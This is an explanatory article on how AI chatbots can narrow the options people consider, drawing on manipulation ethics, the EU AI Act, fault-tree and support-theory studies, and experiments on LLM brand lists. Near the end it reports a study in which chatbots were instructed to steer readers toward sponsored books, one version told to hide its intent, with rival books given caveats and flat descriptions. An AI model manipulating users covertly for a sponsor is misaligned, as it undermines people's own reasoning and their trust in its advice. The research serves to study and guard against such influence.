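# How AI systems could narrow the options people consider: research on gradual persuasion and weakened critical evaluation

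## What narrowing, manipulation and critical evaluation mean

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. People use them to find information, get advice and think through problems. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science study how these conversations change what people believe. A chatbot may change someone's belief by giving good reasons. It may also leave the person considering fewer possibilities than before and less inclined to check those that remain.

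A shop owner whose sales have fallen asks a chatbot why. Five explanations fit what she knows: she raised her prices in March, a rival opened two streets away, road works closed the nearest car park in April, two of her best-selling lines ran out, and households in the town have less to spend. The chatbot replies that sales often fall after a price rise, which is true, and asks how large hers was. She types twelve per cent, and it replies that many customers notice a rise of that size, which is also true. By the sixth message she is asking which prices to cut first, and the conversation has not covered the other four explanations.

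Nothing in the exchange was false, but it left out the other four explanations and an obvious check. Her weekly takings would show whether the fall began in March, with the new prices, or in April, with the road works.

A person's option set is the alternatives she has in mind when judging, here the five explanations. Narrowing occurs when options drop out of this set without enough evidence against them to justify it. Good advice can also reduce the set. If the owner had mentioned that the car park reopened before her sales fell, dropping the road works would have been ordinary reasoning. Ending a conversation with one explanation is therefore not proof of narrowing, because the others may have been dropped for good reason.

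### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines persuasion as the widest category, covering any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion is the benign kind, which openly offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately circumvents or degrades the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. Deception is the special case of deliberately causing a false belief.

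Nudging and coercion are related to manipulation but distinct from it. A nudge changes how choices are presented, as when a cafeteria manager puts healthier food at eye level. Coercion forcibly restricts the choices. A chatbot that invented a survey of the owner's customers would be deceiving her. If it listed all five explanations with price at the top, it would be nudging her. A software supplier that locked her till until she cut her prices would be coercing her.

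Narrowing differs from coercion, though both leave a person choosing from fewer options. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes changing the options open to someone from changing how she understands them. A coerced person loses options, but she knows it and can still decide for herself. The shop owner still has all her options, and could walk over to the car park this afternoon. But she is considering fewer of them, and nothing in the conversation prompted her to notice.

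Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as hidden influence, which can use accurate information. In their example, a drinker loves martinis and worries about his weight. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him openly, and he can knowingly resist or give in. If they quietly share accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that he will see them, they manipulate him, even though he ends up with the decision he himself thinks better. On this account, whether the shop owner was manipulated depends on a fact she cannot see. If a firm that sells discounting software instructed the chatbot to push the price explanation, the firm manipulated her. If the chatbot merely produced the most common explanation for falling sales, no one manipulated her, because Susser and his co-authors count hidden influence as manipulation only when someone intends it.

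The philosopher Robert Noggle locates what is wrong with manipulation in the state of mind it produces. He sets out this view and its rivals in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). On his view, there are norms for beliefs, desires and emotions, and a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and a pattern of attention falls short if the person dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice at hand. The second fault closely fits the shop owner's case, since every belief she acquired was true.

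Each account has counterexamples. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are rarely hidden, yet most people call them manipulative. Susser and his co-authors accept that their account excludes these tactics, and classify them as coercion or as persuasion by bad reasons. Noggle's account of faulty states of mind can explain guilt trips, which make a person feel more guilt than she should. It has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which he has since tried to cover by treating giving in to pressure as another kind of mistake, a failure of will.

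Any reply to the owner has to put some explanation first, and a short one has to leave some out. Deliberate selection can still be manipulative, although some defenders of nudges infer that it cannot be, because some selection is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters them with the example of Jones, who cannot help bumping into people on a packed subway car but is not therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. This example addresses deliberate steering but not unplanned omission, which may well be more common with chatbots. Michael Klenk's proposal, described in the same entry, comes closer to covering such omissions because it defines a manipulator as someone who influences people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. That indifference would still have to be someone's, most plausibly that of the company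 that built or deployed the system.

For interpreting experiments, it is enough to define manipulation as influence, intended or not, that works by bypassing or impairing a person's capacity to reason. Whether the chatbot manipulated the shop owner then depends on how the conversation affected her reasoning, which is an empirical question.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and her co-authors distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the influence itself, which undercuts a person's deliberation. On their definition, all manipulation does this, whatever the outcome. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation also changes what a person believes or does in a way that goes against her interests. In the example of the chatbot with the software firm's instructions, the owner suffers process harm whether or not its explanation is right. If the March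 prices really were the cause, she still gets her sales back. If the car park was the cause, she also suffers outcome harm, because she gives away part of her margin on every sale. She could also lose money without any process harm, if an adviser laid out all five explanations fairly and the evidence happened to mislead them both.

Not everyone includes harm in the definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes apparent cases of manipulation that are not clearly harmful, along with the reply that even helpful manipulation displaces a person's own deliberation. The paper also discusses a simple test that counts any significant change from a person's initial state as harm. This is far too strict as a general test, because it would count a chatbot teaching the shop owner something as harm.

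Process harm is difficult to observe, so Akbulut and colleagues use a stand-in. They count how often a model's replies contain any of eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making the person doubt her surroundings
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Omitting alternatives is not among them, so the conversation about the shop would score zero. As a proxy for outcome harm, they measure how much people's beliefs and behaviour change relative to a comparison group, and they acknowledge that this change can reflect ordinary persuasion as well as manipulation.

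European law gives outcomes much more weight. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (the DeepMind paper's paraphrase omits the second group). The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". They must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a manner that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to that person or to others. Because all of these conditions must be met, the ban does not cover a changed belief that never leads to a decision, however the chatbot brought it about.

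Under the European Commission's guidance, the ban can apply even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully" in the article, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy. The exception is when the result was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. The guidance includes financial loss as a harm and lists severity, cumulative effects and reversibility as factors in whether a harm is significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also include a general-purpose chatbot as an example of a system that could fall under the ban, and call for its provider to build in safeguards before release.

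A few weeks of lost margin would probably not count as significant harm, though losing the shop might. A chatbot could therefore narrow the thinking of many people and stay within the law if it harmed each of them only slightly. Under the DeepMind definition, every case of deliberate narrowing would still involve process harm. The article has applied since February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under it.

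### When people weigh arguments and when they rely on cues

Critical evaluation is checking a claim against reasons, evidence and alternatives before accepting it. Nobody does this for every claim. The best-known account of when people do it is the elaboration likelihood model, which the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration is their term for thinking about the arguments in a message. When people elaborate a lot, they take the central route. They compare the arguments with what they know, raise objections, and decide whether to change their minds based on how well the arguments hold up. When they elaborate little, they take the peripheral route and rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise, a confident tone or the number of reasons given. How much they elaborate depends on their motivation, especially whether the matter affects them,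 and on their ability, which includes time, knowledge and freedom from distraction.

An experiment that Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman published in 1981 shows the pattern. Students heard a proposal that their university should require everyone to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some were told that the rule might start the next year, when it would apply to them, and others that it would start in ten years. The researchers varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, and whether they supposedly came from an expert commission or a high-school class. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the rest responded mainly to the source. The model also predicts that beliefs formed through the central route last longer and are more resistant to counterarguments.

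The shop owner has good reason to think hard, because her living depends on the answer. She may be thinking hard about how price-sensitive her customers are and which lines to discount. But a person can examine every argument in front of her without noticing that others are missing, so Petty and Cacioppo's model needs a supplement. They allow that extensive thinking can be biased, which covers part of the problem. Narrowing and weak evaluation are still different, so an experiment that shows one does not establish the other.

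Relying on cues is often the best way to decide when time is short and the source is good. A patient in an emergency, for example, would probably do worse by checking her cardiologist's advice against her own reading than by following it. Susser and his co-authors similarly concede that people cannot reflect on every influence on their decisions, and that they manage because their ordinary assumptions about who is advising them, and why, are mostly reliable.

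The objection is sound only if the source is good on this kind of question and the cue varies with the quality of its advice. If a chatbot writes in the same assured prose whether it is right or wrong, the owner cannot use its assurance to judge the advice. A hidden sponsor would also undermine her assumption about why she is getting this advice. Her trust alone is not evidence of a problem. It matters more whether she would reject bad advice, because independent judgement means being able to do that and to reach and defend a view without the adviser present.

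### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from experiments with a similar design. For example, 400 shop owners might read the same facts about a shop that raised its prices and lost sales. Each rates, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the price rise caused the fall in sales. Half then talk to a chatbot instructed to argue that it did. The other half, the control condition, read a fixed text, or static message. Everyone then rates the explanation again.

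Researchers split the owners into two halves by random assignment, which makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the treatment. If the owners chose for themselves, those who picked the chatbot might already trust chatbots, and a difference in ratings could reflect that trust rather than the chatbot's effect.

If the chatbot group moves from 40 to 58 on average and the control group from 40 to 46, the effect size is the difference between the two changes, 18 minus 6, or 12 percentage points (pp). It measures the combined effect of the information and the conversation if the control group read nothing, but only what the conversation added if the control group read a text with the same facts. In the DeepMind experiments, which tested the model Gemini 3 Pro, the control group turned over information cards that also leaned to one side, so the effect size compares a slanted conversation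 with slanted reading.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report an odds ratio instead. If 30 of 100 owners in the chatbot group decide to cut their prices, against 15 of 100 in the control group, the odds are 30 to 70 and 15 to 85. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.4. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The share of owners who decided to cut prices only doubled here, though readers easily take 2.4 to mean "2.4 times as likely".

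A different sample of 400 owners would give a somewhat different result, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. A 95% interval of 7 to 17 percentage points around the estimate of 12 comes from a method that would capture the true effect about 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. An interval from −3 to 27 would include zero, so the data would be compatible with no effect.

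The outcome that researchers record matters as much as the statistics, because belief, choice and obedience are different outcomes. A rating measures belief, but an owner may come to believe the price explanation without choosing to cut her prices. She obeys when she follows an instruction against her own judgement. Evidence about one of these outcomes cannot be applied to the others without further work.

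Ratings also don't show whether an owner's options have narrowed. An owner who weighed all five explanations and settled on price could give the same rating of 58 as one who forgot the other four. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask each owner which explanations she is considering, before and after the conversation, and why she dropped any of them.

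## How a shorter list of options changes judgement

Suppose the shop owner believes that one of her five explanations is the main cause of her falling sales. Before she opens the chatbot, she gives the price rise a 30% chance, the new rival 25%, the road works 20%, the missing stock 15% and tighter household budgets 10%. This time the conversation covers only the price rise and the rival. If she then divides all her belief between those two in the same 30 to 25 ratio, the price rise goes from 30% to about 55% (30/55) and the rival from 25% to about 45%, even though she has no new evidence for either.

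Renormalisation means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 100% again. It would give her the right figure if her records had ruled out the other three explanations, but nobody has ruled them out.

The difference can cost her money. Suppose cutting her prices would lose her £400 a month in margin and bring in £1,000 a month only if the price rise was the cause. At a 30% chance, the cut brings in £300 a month on average, an expected loss of £100. At 55%, it seems to bring in £550, a gain of £150. Anything that pushes her belief above 40% makes the cut look worthwhile.

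Silence about a problem can be evidence when the adviser would have noticed the problem and mentioned it. If a roofer inspects a roof and talks only about the gutter, the householder can infer that the tiles probably have no holes. The owner cannot infer anything about the car park from the chatbot's silence, because she never told the chatbot about it.

### Missing branches

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people treat an unmentioned possibility as a dismissed one, using the example of a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a catch-all category for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 delayed starts each category caused.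 Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the catch-all category was there because the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

A student who noticed the missing branches would have moved their share of the failures to the catch-all. The catch-all got 7.8% of the failures on the full tree, and it should have risen to 46.8% when the starting system, ignition and mischief branches were removed. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that it rose to 14%. The last column below applies the shop owner's calculation to these data by removing the three missing branches from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to 100%.

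| Cause of the failure | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree (29 students) | Full-tree answers, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | – |

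The students with the pruned tree had never seen the full one, yet their average estimates came within about a percentage point of plain renormalisation in every row. Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Their catch-all should have reached 61.1% but reached only 22.7%, compared with the 16.7% that renormalising would have given. This correction was strikingly small, given that the missing branches included the battery, a familiar part of a car that students with the full tree had blamed more than anything else.

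These groups are small, but the researchers ran a second study and got the same result. People who saw a pruned tree again gave each remaining cause a larger share of the failures, and they also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

The students may reasonably have assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the important branches. J. Edward Russo and Karen Kolzow tested that explanation against two others in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (1994). One was availability, where people judge a thing likely when examples of it come to mind easily, and the missing causes did not come to mind. The other was ambiguity about where a cause belongs, as when someone thinks of a worn starter motor and files it under the battery. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately watched people generate causes and sort them into categories. Biased availability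 was the broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse. People had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like, but the tree's credibility accounted for none of the shortfall, which counts against the first explanation, at least for this task.

Newspapers do something similar to the pruned diagrams used in the laboratory, because they cover some causes of death far less than others. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how often 41 causes of death occur. They judged accidents to be as deadly as disease, which killed about 15 times as many people. Barbara Combs and Slovic then counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts, using alternate months over a year. Both papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost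 100 times as many people. Among equally common causes of death, people tended to judge the ones with more coverage to be more common (correlations of .89 and .85 for the two papers). This is weaker evidence than the fault-tree studies, since no one assigned readers to newspapers at random, and Slovic and colleagues allow that public opinion may also shape coverage.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such judgements in *Support Theory* (1994). They start from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that a person can call up for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

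P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose the owner asks herself whether the cause was the price rise or something else. The price rise has a support of 30, and "something else" has only 35 because the phrase is vague and brings little to mind. She therefore judges the price rise to be 30/65, or 46% likely. Now someone unpacks "something else" into the rival, the road works, the missing stock and the household budgets. Each brings some evidence to mind, with support of, say, 25, 20, 15 and 10, for a total of 70. The price rise drops to 30/100, or 30%, even though only the wording of the alternative has changed.

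In the experiments, unpacking a hypothesis raised the probability people gave it, and unpacking the alternative lowered it, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that when people judge the parts of a category one at a time, their answers add up to more than the answer for the whole. Tversky and Koehler found that this effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. The fault-tree students judged frequencies, as the number of failures in every 100, but they still gave "all other problems" only a small part of the share it should have had. In the theory's terms, the category now included three more of the car's systems but gained hardly any support from them.

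A disclaimer therefore does little. An adviser who discusses prices at length can technically cover everything else by adding that other factors may also play a part, but "other factors" is a packed description, much like the catch-all on the pruned tree. The students gave that catch-all too little weight even though it was in front of them and they had been explicitly warned that they would need it.

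The formula is probably not quite right. It implies that if the owner gives the price rise a probability of 40%, she must give "not the price rise" 60% when asked about that instead. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that some pairs of complementary judgements added up to more than 100% and others to less, and they proposed an extension of the theory to account for this. Their objection is to how the theory converts support into a number, and it does not challenge the effect of unpacking.

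### Options that do not come to mind

People can have an accurate opinion of an option and still not choose it because they don't think of it at the time. Marketing researchers therefore divide buying into two stages. The buyer first narrows everything on the market to a consideration set, the few options she will seriously compare, and then chooses from that set.

In *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets*, Nedungadi (1990) reports two experiments in which he changed how easily particular brands came to mind. He then measured which brands people recalled, considered and chose, and how they rated them. He found that changing how easily a brand came to mind could influence people's choices without altering their ratings.

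For example, suppose a man prefers one café to another and goes there whenever he thinks of it. It is down a side street, so at lunchtime he thinks of it only half the time, while he thinks of the other café nine times in ten. He therefore eats at his favourite on 50% of days and at the other on 45%, and on the remaining 5% he thinks of neither. If a poster then brings his favourite to mind nine times in ten, he eats there on 90% of days and at the other on 9%, even though his opinion of the food at both is unchanged.

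The poster helped him in this case. If the owner of the second café had found a way to keep him from thinking of his favourite, he would have eaten there less often, and a survey of his opinions would have detected nothing in either case. Reminders have a limit, though. A poster for the second café would bring it almost no extra lunches, because he chooses the first whenever he thinks of both. He would eat at the second more often only if the first came to mind less often.

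### Eliminating options in stages

Options can also disappear in stages rather than all at once, with each stage looking reasonable. Suppose the chatbot first asks the owner whether the trouble started inside the shop (the price rise or the missing stock, 45% together) or outside it (the rival, the road works or household budgets, 55% together). She picks "outside" because it is likelier, then blames the rival, the likeliest of the three explanations there, even though the price rise was the likeliest single explanation overall. If the chatbot had instead asked an equally straightforward question, whether the cause lay in the trade (prices, stock or the rival, 70%) or in the town (road works or budgets, 30%), she would have picked "trade" and then blamed the price rise.

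An agenda is an order for comparing and eliminating options. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine recount how they came to study agendas through their flying club, which had to decide by majority vote, in one meeting, which aircraft to keep. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those that remained. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded from their research that, within some range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling the agenda alone, but they said nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

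An example with three voters shows why an agenda can have such power. The first voter ranks the fleets A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the chair puts A against B first and then the winner against C, the club gets C. If she starts with B against C, it gets A, and if she starts with A against C, it gets B. The fleet that enters last wins each time, so she can get any fleet she likes by choosing the order of the votes.

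*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) describes the agenda's effect as clearly established only for experiments in which committee members could hardly talk to one another. Voters who look ahead can also protect themselves by voting against a favourite that they know will lose in the next round. Theorists had concluded that this weakens the agenda setter considerably. Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz replied in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* that this result holds for one neatly structured type of agenda. Legislatures such as the US Congress also use other types, and when these are included the agenda has more influence even over voters who look ahead.

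These results don't apply directly to a single person. Each of the three voters has a consistent ranking, and only the group's preferences are circular. Someone who knows all her options and ranks them firmly will choose the same one whatever the order of the comparisons, as long as she compares the options themselves. The shop owner went wrong because she compared groups of explanations. An agenda can also affect a person whose preferences are unsettled, and models of individual choice cover that case.

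The simplest model, the constant ratio model, applies the shop owner's renormalisation to products. If one option disappears, the others keep their old proportions. *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (Hauser, 1986) illustrates the problem with a buyer who is equally likely to choose a Honda Accord or a Buick Skyhawk. If a dealer adds a second, slightly different Accord, the model gives each car a one-in-three chance, so the buyer's chance of choosing an Accord rises from 50% to 67%. In reality, the second Accord would mostly take buyers from the first. By the same reasoning, when an option is missing, the option most similar to it gains the most.

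Tversky had proposed a model that allows for this, called elimination by aspects. A buyer picks one feature at random, with features that matter more to her more likely to be picked. She drops every option that lacks it, then repeats this until one option is left. Tversky and Shmuel Sattath studied in 1979 how imposing an order on such choices affects them, and Hauser extended their results. He gives a numerical example in which an option's chance of being chosen rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8.

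His figures fit the televisions he discusses elsewhere in the paper. A buyer puts a high weight on colour (.499) and almost none on black and white (.001), and she is almost indifferent between a console (.251) and a portable (.249). The shop has all four combinations. Left to herself, she can end up with the black-and-white portable in only two ways. She can choose a portable first (probability .249) and then black and white over colour (.002), or she can choose black and white first (.001) and then a portable (.498). Her total chance of choosing it is about 0.1%.

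Now a salesman arranges the sets in two pairs and has her choose a pair first. One pair holds the colour console and the black-and-white portable, and the other holds the colour portable and the black-and-white console. Hauser, following Tversky and Sattath, assumes that a pair attracts her as much as its members did separately, so she picks the first pair 50.2% of the time. Within that pair, the colour console's weights (.251 and .499) total .750, and the portable's (.249 and .001) total .250. She therefore takes the black-and-white portable a quarter of the time when she picks this pair, which gives it an overall chance of 12.5%. The colour console falls from 50% to about 38%. The black-and-white portable gains because the salesman has put its most damaging competitor, the colour portable, which is just as portable and also has colour, in the other pair.

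He would have achieved nothing by grouping the sets in the obvious way, consoles against portables or colour against black and white. Hauser proves that such groupings don't change the choice probabilities under elimination by aspects. Agendas that work as knockout tournaments do change them. If the first round pairs the two colour sets with each other and the two black-and-white sets with each other, a black-and-white set is certain to reach the final. With the same weights, a black-and-white set then wins about 13% of the time, compared with 0.2% in a free choice.

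Hauser derives all of these results by assuming that people choose as the model describes, and he leaves it as an empirical question whether buyers adopt a sequence that a salesman suggests. He reports that Tversky and Sattath found their related model fitted choices among celebrities, political parties, academic disciplines and shades of grey, which is some reason to take the model seriously. But the jump from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8 comes from the equations, with weights chosen to make it large.

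### Where the effect weakens

Knowing the subject helps people allow for missing options, but only partly. The fault-tree researchers repeated their study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. The 16 mechanics who saw a pruned tree gave the catch-all 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%, judging by the answers of 13 others who saw the full tree. If they had made no allowance for the missing branches and only rescaled the remaining ones in proportion, they would have given it 9.7%. They therefore made about a third of the necessary correction, while students with the same pruned tree had made almost none. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, though the comparison is rough because the groups were so small. Chezy Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found that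 people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a pruned tree than people who knew less, but still didn't adjust completely.

Hauser suggests why novices might be more exposed to agendas as well. Someone who knows the restaurants in her town can pick the best of each kind and compare those. A tourist has to start with a category, such as a price range, and may rule out the best restaurant before learning about it. Hauser offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

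As the café and committee examples show, firm preferences protect people because a strongly preferred option tends to come to mind without help and to win comparisons. The shop owner has no such protection, since she has no favourite explanation and is asking because she does not know.

Showing people a list is a more direct remedy. In *Measuring Consideration Sets through Recall or Recognition*, Nordfält, Hjalmarsson and colleagues compared two ways of finding out which brands people consider, in a study of 670 households. Measures based on recognition produced larger sets of brands than measures based on recall, so people can easily be reminded of some options they don't recall at a given moment. Recognising a brand takes little effort, though, so some of the additional brands may never have been serious candidates. Support theory suggests that such a list works best when it names each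 alternative separately.

People who have no list of options can try to think of alternatives themselves. The best-known technique is to consider the opposite, which Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested in 1984. Students who favoured or opposed the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, one suggesting that it does and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find more fault with the study that contradicts their view and end up more convinced that they were right. The researchers asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They asked others to consider at every step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, and those students no longer showed the bias.

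Having a specific alternative to think about seems to have helped, while good intentions did not. The technique suits a question with two sides, but the shop owner's has five. The opposite of "it was the price rise" is only "it was not the price rise", a packed description that names none of the other causes. She would do better to ask what her weekly takings would look like if the road works were to blame, and then ask the same about the stock. But she has to think of the road works first, and she is least likely to do that when a conversation has pushed them out of her mind.

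### The case for short lists

A longer list is not always better, because comparing options takes time. In *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (1990), Hauser and Wernerfelt argue that a rational consumer forms a consideration set by weighing the benefit of having more options against the effort of deciding among them.

A simple example shows how to calculate the trade-off. Suppose the owner is looking for a supplier. Each supplier would save her between nothing and £100, with all amounts equally likely, and she can't tell how much until she has read the offer. If she reads one offer, she saves £50 on average. The best of two saves her £66.70 on average, the best of three £75, the best of four £80 and the best of five £83.30. If reading each offer takes £6 worth of her time, the third is worth reading because it adds £8.30, but the fourth is not because it adds only £5. She is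 therefore right to stop at three and ignore the rest. If an adviser summarised the offers so well that each took only £2 worth of her time, she should read six, so good advice of this kind should lengthen her list.

A short list can improve a decision as well as reduce the effort it takes. The owner may have only one free afternoon to investigate her sales. If she spends it on two explanations, she can check both properly, but if she divides it among five, she may learn too little about any of them to rule it out. It makes sense to start with the price rise and the rival, which together have 55% of the probability. But choosing to check these first gives her no reason to think the road works, the stock or the household budgets any less likely, and they still have 45% between them. If she rules out both the price rise and the rival, she can then rescale the remaining probabilities to total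 100%. The road works rise from 20% to 44%, the missing stock to 33% and the household budgets to 22%.

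## AI assistants that select and steer the options

If the shop owner asks a chatbot for suppliers, it may give her five names, and she cannot tell which firms it left out or how many. With a trade directory, she would know that she had skipped the rest if she stopped after three entries.

### Lists without a second page

Shops, search engines and recommendation systems also limit what people see, but they select from an existing stock of options, such as a retailer's catalogue, published web pages or a platform's inventory. Someone who dislikes the first page of search results can open the second. An LLM working without web search has no such stock. It produces brand names from statistical patterns in its training text, and nobody at the company that built it picked those brands. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*,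 call the result a generated set. The set may change when someone asks the same question again.

To find out what a generated set omits, researchers need an independent list of what it could have included, just as the fault-tree researchers needed a full tree. Malthouse and colleagues compiled such lists for cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. They started from market data and added brands that LLMs had named in trial runs. They then asked six models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) for up to five brands in each category, without giving any information about the shopper. They repeated each request 40 times per model, which produced 1,200 lists.

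The researchers recorded how often each brand appeared and how high it ranked. They measured rank by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a brand's scores across all the lists. A brand scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 when it is absent. A brand that came second in half the lists and was missing from the rest would average 0.25.

Every list of drills had the same five brands: DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. A buyer who checked one of these AI models against another company's would have got the same names, perhaps in a different order. Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared, nor did L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer among the jackets or Braun and Philips among the coffee makers.

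Popularity explained little of this. The two best-known cruise lines ranked near the top, but Disney's, also well known, rarely appeared. For drills and jackets, the lists tended to include premium brands. Brands that people often searched for on Google tended to rank higher, though this correlation does not prove that the searches caused the higher rankings.

Some of the missing brands reappeared when the requests described the shopper's needs. The researchers wrote 20 requests from imaginary drill buyers, including one who learns from online videos and builds things at weekends, and Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the resulting lists. L.L.Bean appeared in only 5.4% of the lists for 20 requests from imaginary hikers. When the researchers used wording from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% for Craftsman and 88.5% for L.L.Bean. The models could therefore produce both names,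 but seldom did so in response to ordinary requests. A shopper could hardly use the marketing wording without having already looked into the brand.

Malthouse and colleagues studied what the models wrote and did not test any shoppers. They also switched off web search, which many consumer chatbots use, so the lists people get in practice may differ. Leaving a brand off a list does not by itself narrow the options a person considers, since someone who grew up with Craftsman tools will probably think of them anyway. The list matters more to people who do not know the market, who also have the most reason to ask for one.

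### Changing the order

An assistant can also leave every option in place and put one of them first. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, as part of two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 titles and chose one to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

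One group used an ordinary search engine, which showed ten books per page with two sponsored books at the top. A second group talked to a chatbot that retrieved five matching books at a time, put the sponsored one first and described them all neutrally. The chatbot ran on one of five models, assigned at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

In the search group, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% in the chatbot group. The difference of 4.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Appearing first in the chat did have a small effect, since 26.8% is reliably above 20%.

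In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) found that a much larger rearrangement also had little effect. They asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. Each person saw the catalogue in random order, in a general order produced by ChatGPT, or in an order ChatGPT had personalised for them. The three groups made similarly varied choices. They also chose similarly unusual titles, apart from a small difference between the random and personalised orders.

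Participants in that study could browse all 150 titles before deciding. Order may matter more to someone who reads two suggestions and stops. The book experiment doesn't settle that either, because it recorded whether people chose a sponsored book but not how many books they seriously considered.

### Arguing for one option and against the rest

Salvi and his co-authors also instructed the same five models to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, and changed nothing else about the display. The share of people choosing a sponsored book rose to 61.2%. In two further versions, they either added a warning with "Sponsored" labels or told the model to hide what it was doing.

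| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, instructed to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average of individual scores across everyone in the group. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

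The rival books stayed on the screen, but the chatbots described them differently. In the basic persuasion group, the description of a sponsored book was 67 words longer on average. The chatbots attached caveats and warnings to the other books far more often (a gap of 55 percentage points), and more often gave them flat, minimal descriptions (a gap of 42 points). A reader can still choose a book described in a single dull line, but the description gives her little reason to. Support theory describes a similar effect in explanations, where "something else" stays on the list but brings hardly anything to mind.

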